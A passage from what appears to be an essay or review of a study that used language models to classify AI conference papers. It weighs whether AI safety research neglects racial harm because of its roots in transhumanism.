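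Silva and Oduro tested this. They stated three expectations and what results would contradict them, and used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, none made it central, and none named Black communities.

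Some of this follows from the definitions. The models had to put each paper in one main category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, while safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. So a paper mainly about racial discrimination would nearly always count as ethics. Other findings are harder to explain this way. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Most AI companies' safety frameworks set out what the company must do if a model could help build weapons, but have no such rule for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions.

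Safety researchers do overlook these harms, but it is less clear that the field's ancestry is the reason. The 254 papers about race make up about 0.4% of the collection, and the eight safety papers that mention race are also about 0.4% of the 2,182. This comparison favors the safety papers, since they only had to mention race, while the others had to focus on it. But outside the three ethics conferences, only about one paper in 600 focused on race, and most of those papers came from branches of machine learning with no roots in transhumanism. A better test would compare safety papers by people from the LessWrong and effective altruist communities with safety papers by university researchers with no ties to either. If the first group mentioned racial harm much less often, the history Gebru and Torres describe would help to explain the neglect.
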